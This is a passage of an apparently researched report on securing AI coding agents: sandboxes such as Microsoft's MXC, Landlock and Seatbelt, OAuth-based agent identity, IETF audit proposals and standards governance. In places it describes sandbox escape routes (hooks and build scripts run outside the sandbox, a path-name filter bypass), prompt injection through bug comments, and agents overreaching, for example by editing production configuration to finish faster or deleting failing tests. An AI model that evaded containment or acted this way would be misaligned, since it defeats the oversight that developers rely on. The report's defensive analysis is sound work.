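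| Date | What Microsoft did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Announced agent accounts, the workspace, folder permissions and signing | Preview "coming soon" |
| November–December 2025 | Began giving the workspace to Windows Insiders, who test early versions, and added folder choices for each agent | Preview, off by default |
| June 2026 | Introduced MXC, with process and session isolation | Early preview for developers |
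| October 2026 | Released MXC 1.0 | Generally available, but only in agents whose developers add it |

These features don't automatically protect someone who installs a coding agent on a new Windows computer. An administrator has to turn on the workspace, and a developer has to build MXC into the agent.

Some of the record-keeping and management tools are also unfinished. Session isolation attributes everything an agent does to the agent's own identity. Coding agents run in the user's session instead, and Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tagging the processes they start. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says that support for distinguishing agent activity from user activity through Entra, its identity service for organisations, will come "soon". Millward's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) says that tools for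 IT departments to manage MXC through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, were still to come.

### What the containers do

*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) describes how session isolation works in the June preview, based on its source code. MXC has Windows create a new user, shares the requested folders with that user, starts a session and runs the program there. Afterwards it stops the session and removes the user. The new user can't open the original user's profile, personal settings or encrypted secrets, because Windows already blocks other accounts from accessing them.

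One of MXC's methods for isolating processes gives the program a new identity that starts with almost no access. MXC then grants access to the permitted folders and creates the program in a suspended state, so it can't run before the restrictions apply. The program also gets a clean set of environment variables instead of inheriting them from whatever started it. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in these settings.

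*Microsoft Execution Containers* gives the example of an agent updating a website. A policy lets it change the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but not edit that configuration. Without a container, the agent might edit the configuration to finish faster and break the live site. The container should block the edit because the agent can't change the policy.

How much protection MXC provides depends on what the developer runs inside the container. The developer can put the whole agent there, including the software around the model, or only the commands the model writes. If only the commands run inside, a file-editing tool that runs outside the container still has all of the user's permissions.

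### Linux and macOS

Linux and macOS don't seem to have an equivalent of Microsoft's agent account, although an administrator can create an ordinary account for an agent by hand. Their main protection is sandboxing by the kernel.

Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, lets a program give up access to files outside chosen folders. The limits also apply to any programs it starts, and none of these programs can remove them. Another Linux feature, seccomp, restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel, such as opening a network connection. Since its release, Landlock has gained network rules, but these work by port number and can't limit a program to particular websites. To allow only certain sites, an agent's maker usually has to send the agent's traffic through a proxy, a separate program that checks each destination.

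The macOS kernel sandbox, Seatbelt, restricts a program according to a written profile. macOS also requires the user's permission before an application can open folders such as Documents or Desktop. When an agent runs in Terminal, however, macOS normally treats its requests for access as Terminal's. A user who allowed Terminal to read Documents may have given the same access to every agent they later run there.

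OpenAI's command-line version of Codex uses these features by default, with Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, but users had to turn it on. Anthropic chose a stronger design for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Holmwood describes how Cowork runs the agent inside a Linux virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel.

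GitHub Copilot's command-line agent had adopted MXC's process isolation by June. According to Millward, Codex and the open-source agent OpenClaw also supported MXC by October, while support in Claude Code was still to come. That list doesn't show which agents turn MXC on for new users.

Claude Code's auto mode can recognise that a command is a bad idea even when a sandbox would allow it, but it misses some dangerous commands. A working sandbox blocks every action outside its limits, however harmless the action looks, so the two methods complement each other.

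### Actions that apps declare

Phones already separate apps from each other. Android normally gives every app its own user ID, much as Microsoft gives agents their own account. iOS also puts each app in a sandbox. An AI assistant on either system can't simply open another app's private files, so it depends on what that app makes available.

Apps use Apple's App Intents or Android's AppFunctions to declare actions that an assistant can request. A notes app might declare "create note", with a title and text as inputs. The assistant supplies the inputs, and the notes app creates the note using its own permissions, so the assistant doesn't need access to the user's other notes.

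Apple lets developers require the user to unlock the device or confirm an action before it runs. On Android, an app needs a permission named EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS to call another app's functions. This is the closest either phone system has to a permission for agents, although it describes what an app can do and not whether an AI model controls the app.

A declared action is a much narrower permission than access to a folder, but it doesn't suit most coding work. A coding agent is useful because it can run commands that nobody declared in advance. A developer could declare a single "run tests" action, but the tests are code, which the agent can rewrite.

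### An agent repairs a test suite

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix three failing tests in an online shop's Python code. The table compares the access this job requires with the access the agent has.

| | What the job needs | Reach without a sandbox | Reach with a tight sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The shop's code, a temporary folder, Python and its libraries | Everything the developer can open, including other customers' projects | Write access to the code and temporary folder; read access to Python and its libraries |
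| Credentials | A password for a local test database | SSH keys, cloud access keys, publishing tokens and saved logins | The test password |
| Network | The test database, and PyPI if a package is missing | Any address | The test database and PyPI |
| Commands | Python, the test runner, pip and Git | Any program the developer can run | Any available program, within the limits above |

The last row differs least because most sandboxes let an agent run any command and restrict only what the command can affect. This is sensible, since Python alone can do almost anything other programs can.

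Suppose the missing package contains a token-stealing program like Shai-Hulud. Without a sandbox, the program can search the developer's home folder and send whatever it finds to the attacker. In the tight sandbox, it finds only the test password and can't contact the attacker's server. It could still damage the shop's code, but the developer can restore that from a copy on another computer.

CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) gives an even stricter sample MXC policy. The command can read the current folder, has no outgoing network access and must finish within 30 seconds. An agent couldn't repair the tests because it couldn't save its changes. The developer has to add write access to the code, but if they install the packages before the agent starts, it doesn't need network access to PyPI.

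To repair the three failing tests, the agent needs permission to change them, so even the strictest workable policy lets it delete them. The developer has to catch any deletion by reading the patch.

### Approval fatigue

A sandbox can make permission prompts more useful by making them rarer. If the agent runs 40 commands during the repair, a developer who wants to approve each one sees 40 prompts. In a sandbox, the agent can run most of them without approval and ask only when it needs something outside, such as access to PyPI. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts, so a developer will probably pay more attention to one unusual prompt than to the fortieth routine one.

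One of Microsoft's stated goals is for users to approve "all queries for user data as well as actions taken". Taken literally, this would produce so many prompts that many people would stop reading them. Windows users can stop the folder prompts by choosing "Allow always", but there don't seem to be any published figures on how many do. The best evidence on how people respond to approval prompts still comes from Claude Code, whose users approve nearly every prompt and often bypass the checks altogether.

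Skipping prompts is much less dangerous when a sandbox remains in place, but Codex has an option that turns off both, though its name includes the word "dangerously". CodeReport Global warns that MXC's audit mode, which is meant for diagnosing problems, also disables the sandbox's security. A developer whose policy keeps blocking legitimate work might turn on audit mode and forget to turn it off.

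### What a useful sandbox lets through

An agent that can download code from GitHub can often upload data there too. If the sandbox allows access to all of GitHub, a malicious package could send the user's code to a repository that the attacker owns, even if the sandbox blocks unfamiliar addresses.

When first released, the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code restricted reading less tightly than writing, so a command could open private files well outside the project. This does little harm if the command has no network access, but once the user allows even one site that accepts uploads, the command can send those files there.

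An agent can also add a command to the shop's build script or to a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically at moments such as saving a commit. If the developer later builds the project or commits a change outside the sandbox, the command runs with all of the developer's permissions. Mini Shai-Hulud used a similar method when it changed Claude Code's settings. A sandbox can make hooks and settings files read-only, but the agent may need to change the build script to do its job, so someone has to check that script before running it.

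A local sandbox cannot control what an agent does on a remote service once the agent is allowed to log in. If the agent holds a GitHub token that can delete repositories, only GitHub can refuse the deletion, so the service that issued the token has to limit it.

### Flaws in the sandbox

Sandboxes also contain mistakes. In the June preview, Microsoft warned on MXC's project page that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Some of the policies MXC generated gave programs too much access.

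Holmwood describes one such problem in session isolation. When MXC shared a folder with the agent, Windows also shared everything inside it, so a request for the C: drive could have exposed the whole disk. Microsoft added an emergency filter that dropped requests for whole drives and important system folders, which it identified by name. In a code comment, Microsoft acknowledged that other spellings could get past the filter, including PROGRA~1, an old short name for Program Files, and said that the proper fix belonged in Windows itself.

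These problems date from the preview, and Microsoft now presents MXC as ready for general use, but nobody has independently certified its security. Programs in a process sandbox also still share the computer's kernel, so a single kernel flaw may let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker normally also has to defeat the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. In June, Microsoft announced plans for very small virtual machines for riskier work, citing AI models' growing ability to escape sandboxes. These virtual machines were still experimental in October.

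### A common permission vocabulary

MXC is already an attempt at a common policy language for desktop systems. A developer writes one policy, and MXC translates it into the native controls of Windows, Linux or macOS. In the June preview, MXC couldn't yet exclude a particular path or filter network traffic by host on Windows, and its proxy setting didn't work on macOS. Two Windows computers could also enforce the same policy differently, because MXC chose an enforcement method based on what each machine supported.

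A shared vocabulary seems feasible for simple permissions, such as reading one folder, writing to another or contacting a particular address. Each desktop system can enforce these, though sometimes only with the help of a proxy. A standard would also have to define what happens when a system can't enforce part of a policy. The safe response is to refuse to run the program, as CodeReport Global advises, because otherwise the developer may wrongly believe the protection is in place.

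Extending the vocabulary to phones would be harder, because permission to read a project folder has no obvious equivalent in an app that offers only "create note". App Intents, AppFunctions and WebMCP all describe named actions with defined inputs, so they could plausibly share a format. Agreeing on what the actions mean would take longer. "Send message" could mean sending a note to a friend or an announcement to every customer of a shop, and a user might want to confirm only the second.

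Microsoft can spread its desktop vocabulary without waiting for a standards body or its competitors, since MXC is open source and uses controls that other operating systems already have. But relying on those controls leaves MXC dependent on companies that never agreed to support it. On macOS, for example, it uses Seatbelt functions that Apple has deprecated and could eventually remove.

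## Protocols for an agent's identity and delegated authority

A remote service has to set its own limits on what an agent can do there. To do that well, it needs information about which agent sent a request, whom the agent is acting for, and what that person allowed. Often the service can identify only the person. For example, if a coding agent opens a pull request with a token that a developer created, the code host records the developer as the sender. Giving the agent its own Windows account doesn't help, because that account isn't visible to the code host.

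Engineers at the IETF are trying to fix this, mostly by reusing existing standards. Much of their work is still in draft.

### What an access token contains

An access token is data that a program sends with a request to show what it may do. Like a hotel key card, it opens only certain doors and eventually expires. Most programs obtain tokens through OAuth, a nearly 20-year-old standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) gives calendar access as a familiar use.

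OAuth token exchange, an extension from 2020, lets a program trade one token for another with narrower permissions. Suppose a developer called Dana asks a coding agent to fix a date bug and propose the change on a code host:

1. Dana signs in to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, and approves the agent's access. The agent receives a token for Dana's account.
2. The agent sends this token back to the server, along with a credential that proves the agent's own identity. It asks for permission to propose changes to one project.
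3. The server verifies both, checks what this agent may do for Dana, and issues a new token.
4. The agent sends the new token to the code host with its pull request. The code host verifies the server's signature and reads the contents.

The new token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://code.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7" },
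  "scope": "date-library.propose-change",
  "exp": 1796480100
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. The "sub" field identifies the user, and "act" identifies the acting agent. The permission in "scope" doesn't cover merging the change or deleting the project. The "exp" field gives the token's expiry time, 14:15 UTC on 5 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970.

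With this token, the code host can label the pull request as an agent's work, or block coding-agent-7 without locking Dana out. Someone who steals the token can only propose changes to one project until the token expires. But the token can't show whether Dana wanted this change. If a comment in a bug report tricks the agent into proposing malicious code, the token still permits the request, so the code host will accept it.

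### When one agent passes the task to another

Suppose the coding agent asks another company's testing agent to add tests to the pull request. If it simply hands over its token, the code host will attribute the tests to coding-agent-7. The testing agent can instead exchange the token for one of its own, which lists both agents:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "testing-agent-3",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7" }
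}
```

The token exchange standard allows this nesting but doesn't require it. Under the standard, the service decides whether to allow a request based only on the user and the current agent, and treats earlier agents as background information. The list can be incomplete if the second company's authorization server leaves out the earlier names, or if one step doesn't use OAuth. Sweeney (2026), a software engineer, asked on an IETF mailing list how a chain of delegation should work when one step uses a cookie or an API key.

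Dana's instruction is also missing, because the token never contained it. The testing agent has only the coding agent's description of the task. If the testing agent rewrites half the library, the token won't show whether Dana asked for that, the coding agent described the task badly, or the testing agent did more than it was asked to.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The request passes through a booking agency's agent to an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user cannot find out which agent made the mistake.

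### The draft on agent authentication

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue that many developers are reinventing existing identity systems. They treat an agent as a workload, an industry term for a running program that has to prove its identity to other programs. Their draft combines OAuth with standards from WIMSE, an IETF working group on workload identity.

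Each agent gets exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential, which it uses to prove that it holds a matching private key. The draft calls fixed API keys an "antipattern", and they have the same weaknesses as npm's old long-lived tokens. A credential tied to a private key is harder to misuse. In the TanStack attack on npm, for example, the attackers copied an identity token from a release job's memory. If that token had required a private key, they would have had to steal the key or use it from inside the job.

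The draft requires the authorization server to confirm a user's approval, for example by sending a notification to the user's phone. A click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization. This would make it harder for an agent to approve its own request. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications isn't well suited to mid-task approvals.

For tasks that pass through several internal services, the draft recommends transaction tokens, each valid only for one transaction with fixed details. An attacker who finds one in a log file can't use it to increase a payment.

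The draft doesn't cover how to turn a task into a set of permissions. It starts from the point where the agent already has a plan and asks for access. Setting the permissions may be the hardest part, because "fix the date bug" doesn't specify which files or services the agent will need. A broad plan lets a misled agent do more damage, while a narrow one leads to more approval requests, which people may stop reading.

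Kasselman and colleagues work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta, Ping Identity, Zscaler and Defakto Security. By 9 September, the WIMSE group had adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. The draft is therefore official work of the group but not an approved standard. The June version was also meant to become an informational document, whose advice would be optional.

### The proposal on auditing

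In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT proposed a working group called AUDIT. Under their draft charter, the group would define common formats for audit records and ways to pass the necessary information between services, but it would not set rules about what companies must audit. A Microsoft employee also backed the request for a meeting (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*).

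The proposal has four types of record. In Dana's case, an interaction record would hold the request to fix the date bug. A delegation record would show that the coding agent gave the testing agent permission to add tests until a certain time. The code host would write an action record when the tests arrived. Any change in either agent's permissions would produce an authorization transition record. All four would carry the same trace identifier, so an investigator could put them in order.

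The table compares this with the minimum audit log in the authentication draft.

| | Authentication draft | Audit proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The agent, and the user or system it acted for | The same, plus earlier agents in the chain |
| What the user asked for | Not in the minimum log | Prompts, approvals and refusals |
| What happened | The tool or service, the requested action and whether the system allowed it | The action, preferably as the receiving service saw it |
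| Changes in permission | Withdrawals and other corrective steps, with their causes | Every grant, extension, reduction, withdrawal and expiry |
| Who keeps the log | Whoever runs the system | Each party, preferably with an independent store |

The two designs don't yet use the same fields for the user and the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in "sub" and the agent in "client_id". Kühlewind and Birkholz, in their sample token, put the agent in "sub" and list the user in a separate chain. They describe their field names as placeholders, but a service that confused the two formats could mistake an agent for its user.

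Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that someone other than the agent keep the records, because an agent's own log can't prove anything to an outsider. Important records would also go into a public or shared log that nobody can alter later. The audit can still fail if a service refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes. It is meant for investigations after the event, so it wouldn't stop an agent from doing harm.

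### The July meeting on agent protocols

On 23 July 2026, the IETF held a "birds of a feather" session in Vienna on a broader proposal for communication between agents. Participants in these sessions discuss whether a subject needs a working group. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) lists staff from Alibaba, Nokia, Huawei and China Mobile among the proposal's supporters. Two engineers from Cisco presented part of the proposal.

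One proposal includes a protocol for long-lived sessions between agents and a framework showing how to combine it with existing standards. In one of its examples, a traveller tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, and the message has to reach the right company through several other agents.

The chairs asked for shows of hands, which were not binding. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that one of the chairs compiled with Claude Code, gives these results among others:

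| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Should it form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Many participants probably wanted the group to exist and expected to rewrite the charter, which would explain the apparent contradiction between supporting a group "with this charter" and rejecting its scope. One supporter also warned against reading "correct" as "complete", since some people may have voted no because they wanted to add something.

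Participants mainly argued about whether agents need a new session protocol. One said this looked like a problem for applications to solve, and another asked why the programs at each end couldn't manage it themselves. MCP's next version was about to remove sessions from the protocol. MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, already handled this kind of work at scale, so a third participant asked why their developers would rebuild them on top of an IETF protocol. Few people were willing to implement the result, which suggests that this last objection was serious.

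Ted Hardie suggested aiming instead to carry a task's context from one organisation to another. Brian Trammell wanted something smaller still, perhaps just an identifier that agents pass along and a few rules for passing it. Stephen Farrell preferred to drop the framework and wait for a working prototype, because nobody had shown that agents could safely pass such complicated authorization information along a chain. Suresh Krishnan defended the framework as a way to make existing standards easier to use together.

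The supporters left identity and authorization to the OAuth and WIMSE groups. Naveed Ihsanullah objected that those groups' credentials expire, but an audit is useful only if someone can later find out who was responsible for the agent. This matters for coding agents, which may run for a few minutes and leave a bug that nobody notices for months.

### What the IETF had chartered by December

According to the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*, the agent protocols group had no charter before the Vienna session. It isn't clear whether it has received one since. The chairs took the dispute over scope back to a mailing list.

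AUDIT was still seeking support in November, when it had its own birds of a feather session at the IETF meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes the discussions there but doesn't report a decision on a charter. In a joint session, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed whether OAuth's client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy. If it refers to the software, a service can't block one misbehaving copy of a popular coding agent without blocking all of them. An identifier for each copy would let the service block just that one, but would also make it easier to track one person's agent.

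One related group, Web Bot Auth, does have a charter; IESG's *WG Action* (2025) announced its formation in October 2025. It works on ways for bots to identify themselves to websites, which would cover some agents but not the chain of delegation behind them. For now, work on agent identity is most settled in WIMSE, an existing group that has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft.

### MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation

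MCP developed outside the IETF. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's largest paying members have seats on a governing board that controls its budget and decides which projects to accept, but MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions.

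Anthropic no longer owns the protocol after the move, so competitors have less reason to avoid it. But the foundation depends on money from companies that sell AI models and cloud services. A small group of maintainers can also change MCP much faster than the IETF can agree on a charter. The version dated 28 July, five days after the Vienna session, made six refinements to how MCP uses OAuth and a related login standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. The foundation therefore still relies on the IETF for the basic rules about tokens, but decides how MCP applies them.

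### NIST's initiative

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) links it to two consultations, one on agent security and one on agent identity.

The identity consultation was based on *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). NIST (2026) used the consultation to ask organisations how they use agents, which standards they rely on, and how to identify, authorise and audit agents and limit prompt injection. The consultation received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk scheduled for 10 November.

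NIST's demonstration project was still listed as "planned" in that description, so the initiative seems to have produced a consultation and plans for a demonstration on identity, but no standard. The NIST centre running the project normally builds example systems from commercial products and existing standards. Its work could show companies how to use OAuth for agents, but it probably won't settle the IETF's disputes.

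### Privacy, exclusion and control by large firms

Better identification would make it easier to decide who should pay when an agent exceeds its budget or buys the wrong thing. It would also expose a lot about the people who use agents. In an example from Flanagan, a travel site might learn that a customer has a medical condition and is flying to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. An audit record could preserve all of this, and a shared trace identifier could let several companies combine what they know.

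To protect users' privacy, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest storing only a cryptographic fingerprint of a conversation in the shared log and giving each service a different identifier for the same user. Services often don't need the user's name, since a token can prove that an agent has permission without revealing who gave it. An authorization server could keep the name and disclose it only if something went wrong. This would hide users' names from the sites their agents visit, but users would have to trust whoever runs the server.

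In practice, the token provider may often be a large company. Anyone can run an OAuth server, but a busy website will find it easier to accept tokens from a few well-known providers than to assess thousands of small ones. Several of the companies behind the authentication draft sell identity services and would benefit from this. Their employees also have relevant expertise, and the draft doesn't require services to use any particular provider.

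A student who builds an agent at home could be shut out if websites accept only agents from those providers. OAuth partly addresses this by letting an agent's developer publish a description of it at a web address instead of registering with every service in advance. A website can still refuse an agent it doesn't recognise. Some sites have a commercial reason to do so, because an agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest product never sees their advertisements. Refusing agents would also hurt disabled people who rely on them to use those sites. Under the charter announced by the IETF, the Web Bot Auth group is at least supposed to address effects on the openness of the web and avoid creating bottlenecks.

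Requiring every agent to identify itself would probably catch few attackers, because a malicious agent can use a person's browser and stolen login to pass as an ordinary customer. The requirement would mainly affect honest developers, so it makes more sense for actions that can do serious harm. Package registries have good reason to check which agent is publishing a release and on whose authority, but sites that host public documentation don't need to identify their readers.

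## Who represents safety in standards bodies

People who write infrastructure standards often discuss safety, but they mean different things by it. Browser and protocol engineers usually mean protecting users' security and privacy. Many programming-language developers mean that a program is reliable, and in particular that it can't corrupt memory. People who study risks from AI often mean preventing large-scale harm, for example from AI systems that help attackers shut down a power grid or that act against the wishes of everyone who runs them.

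W3C, the IETF and the main open-source projects all have people who look after users' security or the reliability of software. None of them appears to have made anyone responsible for preventing large-scale harm from AI.

### Responsibility for each kind of safety

W3C has separate groups that review specifications for privacy and for security. The IETF has directors for security, and Rust has a security team that responds to attacks on crates.io. Reliability is mostly the job of the people who write and review the code. For example, C++ committee members are drafting safety profiles, and Rust's reviewers protect its soundness guarantee.

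The W3C guidance that comes closest to addressing large-scale harm is a set of ethical principles for machine learning on the web. According to the W3C Technical Architecture Group (TAG), one of its members pointed out in September that the WebMCP draft doesn't cite these principles.

The IETF's proposed charter for agent protocols went further and put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope. At the July session in Vienna, Altanai Bisht objected that the protocol should at least provide audit signals so applications could detect misuse such as fake calls. Suresh Krishnan, one of the proposal's supporters, expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent is and what it may do, according to the IETF minutes. But an agent can cause harm while staying within the permissions OAuth gives it.

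The three kinds of safety overlap. A prompt injection flaw that lets an attacker steal one person's email harms that user, but the same flaw in a popular coding agent could expose thousands of companies at once. A security reviewer who found the flaw would prevent both harms, even without considering the larger one.

### The power to block a change

| Body | Who may take part | Who decides | Required safety review | Whether the review can block a change |
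|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C | Anyone in community groups; member organisations and invited experts in working groups | The working group, with a say for all members | Privacy, security, accessibility and internationalisation, before a draft becomes a standard | It can delay a standard, but not a browser release |
| IETF | Anyone | The working group by rough consensus, then a steering group | Every published document must discuss security | Yes, a member of the steering group can hold a document |
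| C++ committee | Experts from national standards bodies, and guests | The committee by consensus, then national bodies by vote | None for every proposal, though a subgroup advises on safety | Only by persuading the people who vote |
| Rust project | Anyone can propose and comment | The teams concerned, by consensus | No separate review | A team member's unresolved concern can hold a decision |
| Linux kernel | Anyone, by email | Maintainers, and finally Torvalds | No separate review | A maintainer can refuse a patch |
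| npm | Anyone can comment on public proposals | GitHub | None by outsiders | Only GitHub can stop a change |
| Windows | Microsoft's staff; outside testers send feedback | Microsoft | Internal review only | Only Microsoft can stop a change |

W3C calls its reviews "horizontal" because each reviewing group examines every specification for one subject. The group writing a specification first answers a questionnaire about the design, and the reviewers then file issues. A working group must show that it sought these reviews before its draft can reach the later stages. A community group, such as the one developing WebMCP, doesn't have to seek them.

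W3C and the IETF have the most formal reviews. Cullen Jennings of Cisco gave the IETF's rigour on privacy and security as a reason to develop agent protocols there. But companies are free to ignore both bodies' specifications, so that rigour only helps if they use the protocols.

### The reviews of WebMCP

WebMCP's developers first discussed it with the TAG at W3C's annual conference in November 2025, and the TAG advised them to continue. According to W3C minutes from December, the TAG's strongest concern was that MCP might not last.

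On 10 February 2026, Google released an early preview of WebMCP in a test version of Chrome. On 28 February, Di Maio (2026), of W3C's AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, warned on a W3C mailing list that the WebMCP draft had no text on accessibility. Its security section contained only a reminder to write the section and a link to a separate document, so the draft had no binding rules for browsers on injected instructions or on asking for users' consent. Companies were already selling WebMCP security scanners and "Agent Readiness" assessments.

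The developers had considered security. Hofmann had recommended the separate document on W3C's security mailing list earlier that month, and wrote that security had been a major topic at the November conference. But W3C's security reviewers still had no threat model (a description of who might attack a system and how). The agenda for W3C's *Security Interest Group Plenary Call* on 28 April included a choice between filing issues and reverse-engineering the threat model that the draft implied.

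In June, InfoQ reported that WebMCP was entering a public trial in Chrome 149. Marcos Cáceres opened the TAG's review on 11 June. According to Dominic Farolino of Google, the developers were not yet ready for it. On 25 June the community group agreed to ask the TAG and W3C's privacy and security groups for formal reviews, partly because it wanted to move WebMCP to a working group (W3C).

By 20 August the security groups had held two sessions and drafted a threat model, but the privacy group had not formally replied. The WebMCP group decided only then to request accessibility and internationalisation reviews, though it had already discussed individual issues with those reviewers (W3C). Chrome's public trial was already under way. When someone at the TAG's 5 August meeting with the developers asked why the matter was urgent, Farolino replied that he didn't think it was.

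In October the TAG wrote that the developers should address its members' concerns before WebMCP ships, but it can't make them. TAG members had trouble choosing a label for the review. One option was "satisfied with concerns", but members recalled that an earlier group had paid attention only to the word "satisfied". Hadley Beeman, a TAG member, expected WebMCP to go ahead even if the TAG said it shouldn't, but didn't think the TAG should change its opinion for that reason.

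### The complaint that vendors moved first

A collection of notes from the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group objects to how WebMCP was developed, not to its technical merits. Google released a working version and a public developer programme while parts of the draft were still blank. Some members of the group that was supposedly developing WebMCP said they had learned about it from the press. The notes, which don't represent a consensus of any W3C body, question whether that group was deliberating or just hosting a specification for two browser makers.

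Brosset (2026) had already rejected the idea that WebMCP came from a single vendor, because Microsoft and Google were developing it together at W3C. But both companies make browsers, so this doesn't address a complaint about browser makers in general.

Browser makers usually test a feature before anyone standardises it, and reviewers can learn from the results. A preview that developers have to turn on also exposes few people to risk. The complaint is stronger against the public trial, in which websites used WebMCP with real visitors before the privacy and accessibility reviewers had reported.

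### Users before site authors

W3C's design principles put users' needs before those of site authors, and authors' needs before those of browser makers. At the August meeting with the TAG, Sarah Drasner of Google worried that the discussion wasn't representing authors and creators, and said they should have a voice in how agents use their sites. Lola Odelola, who chaired the meeting for the TAG, answered that the user comes first, and added that W3C shouldn't standardise an industry practice just because it exists.

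Drasner agreed that users come first, but argued that giving developers more control would also protect users. A developer could mark a tool as read-only, for example, while an agent that works from the page has to guess what a button does. Earlier in the meeting, Matthew Atkinson of the TAG had warned that adding WebMCP to the web with unresolved security problems would make things worse.

The principle specifies whose interests should prevail, but not who gets to define them. Both sides at the meeting claimed to speak for users, though users had not chosen anyone there.

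### Affiliations at three meetings

W3C's minutes usually list the people present without their employers. Membership notices, author lists and email addresses identify some of the employers. The table gives the results for two meetings of the WebMCP group and lists the speakers who presented the agent protocols proposal at the IETF in July.

| Affiliation | W3C, 25 June | W3C, 20 August | IETF presenters, 23 July |
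|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other companies | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Individuals | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unknown | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 22 | 8 |

At the W3C meetings, four of the ten people with a known affiliation in June worked for Google or Microsoft, as did six of the 13 in August. The other companies there were Intel, Meta, Mozilla, Rakuten, Shopify and Shopware. At the IETF, three presenters came from Huawei, two from Cisco and one each from Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba.

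None of the people with a known affiliation came from an AI safety organisation, a civil-society group or a government institute. However, 14 of the 37 W3C attendances were by people whose employers are unknown. When Farolino mentioned Apple's objection, one of those people answered "we see the problem as an HTML specific problem", so Apple may well have been represented.

The IETF figures cover only the presenters, and the minutes describe their affiliations as provisional. About 200 people answered most of the questions put to the room, and the minutes don't list their employers. Attendance is also a poor measure of influence, because some people say nothing at meetings and others contribute mainly in writing.

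At four meetings between May and August, the WebMCP group's chair welcomed 30 new members, according to the minutes (including W3C (2026) for May and W3C for early June). Twelve came from companies, four came from universities and 14 joined as individuals. None joined on behalf of an AI safety organisation, though some of the individuals may work on AI safety.

Civil society is more present in W3C's privacy work. Nick Doty, who chairs a W3C privacy group, has worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties nonprofit. According to TAG minutes from September, Doty had filed an issue about security and privacy problems that the WebMCP draft offered no mitigations for. A count of attendees at WebMCP meetings leaves out this kind of participation.

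### Cost, expertise and sponsorship

Joining a W3C community group or an IETF mailing list is free, and someone with the right expertise can be useful quickly. For example, the chair welcomed Kannadasan Saminathan as a new individual member at the August meeting, and before the next meeting Saminathan had offered to help with the internationalisation review.

Following a proposal to the end takes far more time. The TAG has been reviewing WebMCP since June, and the security group meets every two weeks. Much of the detailed discussion happens at W3C's annual conference, which lasted five days in Dublin this year. The chair encouraged members to attend on both days when the machine learning groups met. Google also hosted a W3C workshop on agents and online shopping in Zurich in September, which filled up almost three weeks beforehand. Engineers whose employers sponsor this work can do it during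 office hours, but volunteers may have to use their holidays and pay for their own travel.

People also need to know how the process works. When Jones raised security concerns about WebMCP in February, he asked how to bring them to the right people at W3C and said he had never been able to get a pull request to work. This is one person's experience, but W3C groups do much of their work on GitHub, and a policy specialist could easily have the same problem.

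Companies that pay for engineers can also do more of the drafting. Two of WebMCP's three editors work for Google, and the third works for Microsoft. When W3C decides whether a working group should take on WebMCP, each member organisation will have one vote, so Google can't outvote a small member. But W3C members pay annual dues, and people who joined the community group as individuals have no vote.

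Rust's Leadership Council consists of representatives from the project's teams, and no more than two of them may be affiliated with the same company (Huss, 2026, *Leadership Council March 2026 Representative Selections*). The limit prevents one employer from dominating the council, but it doesn't pay for anyone else to take part.

These examples don't show how many people stay away because of the costs. A well-funded AI safety organisation could afford to send someone to Dublin but might still decide that their time was better spent elsewhere.

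### The rule on discussing Rust's AI policy

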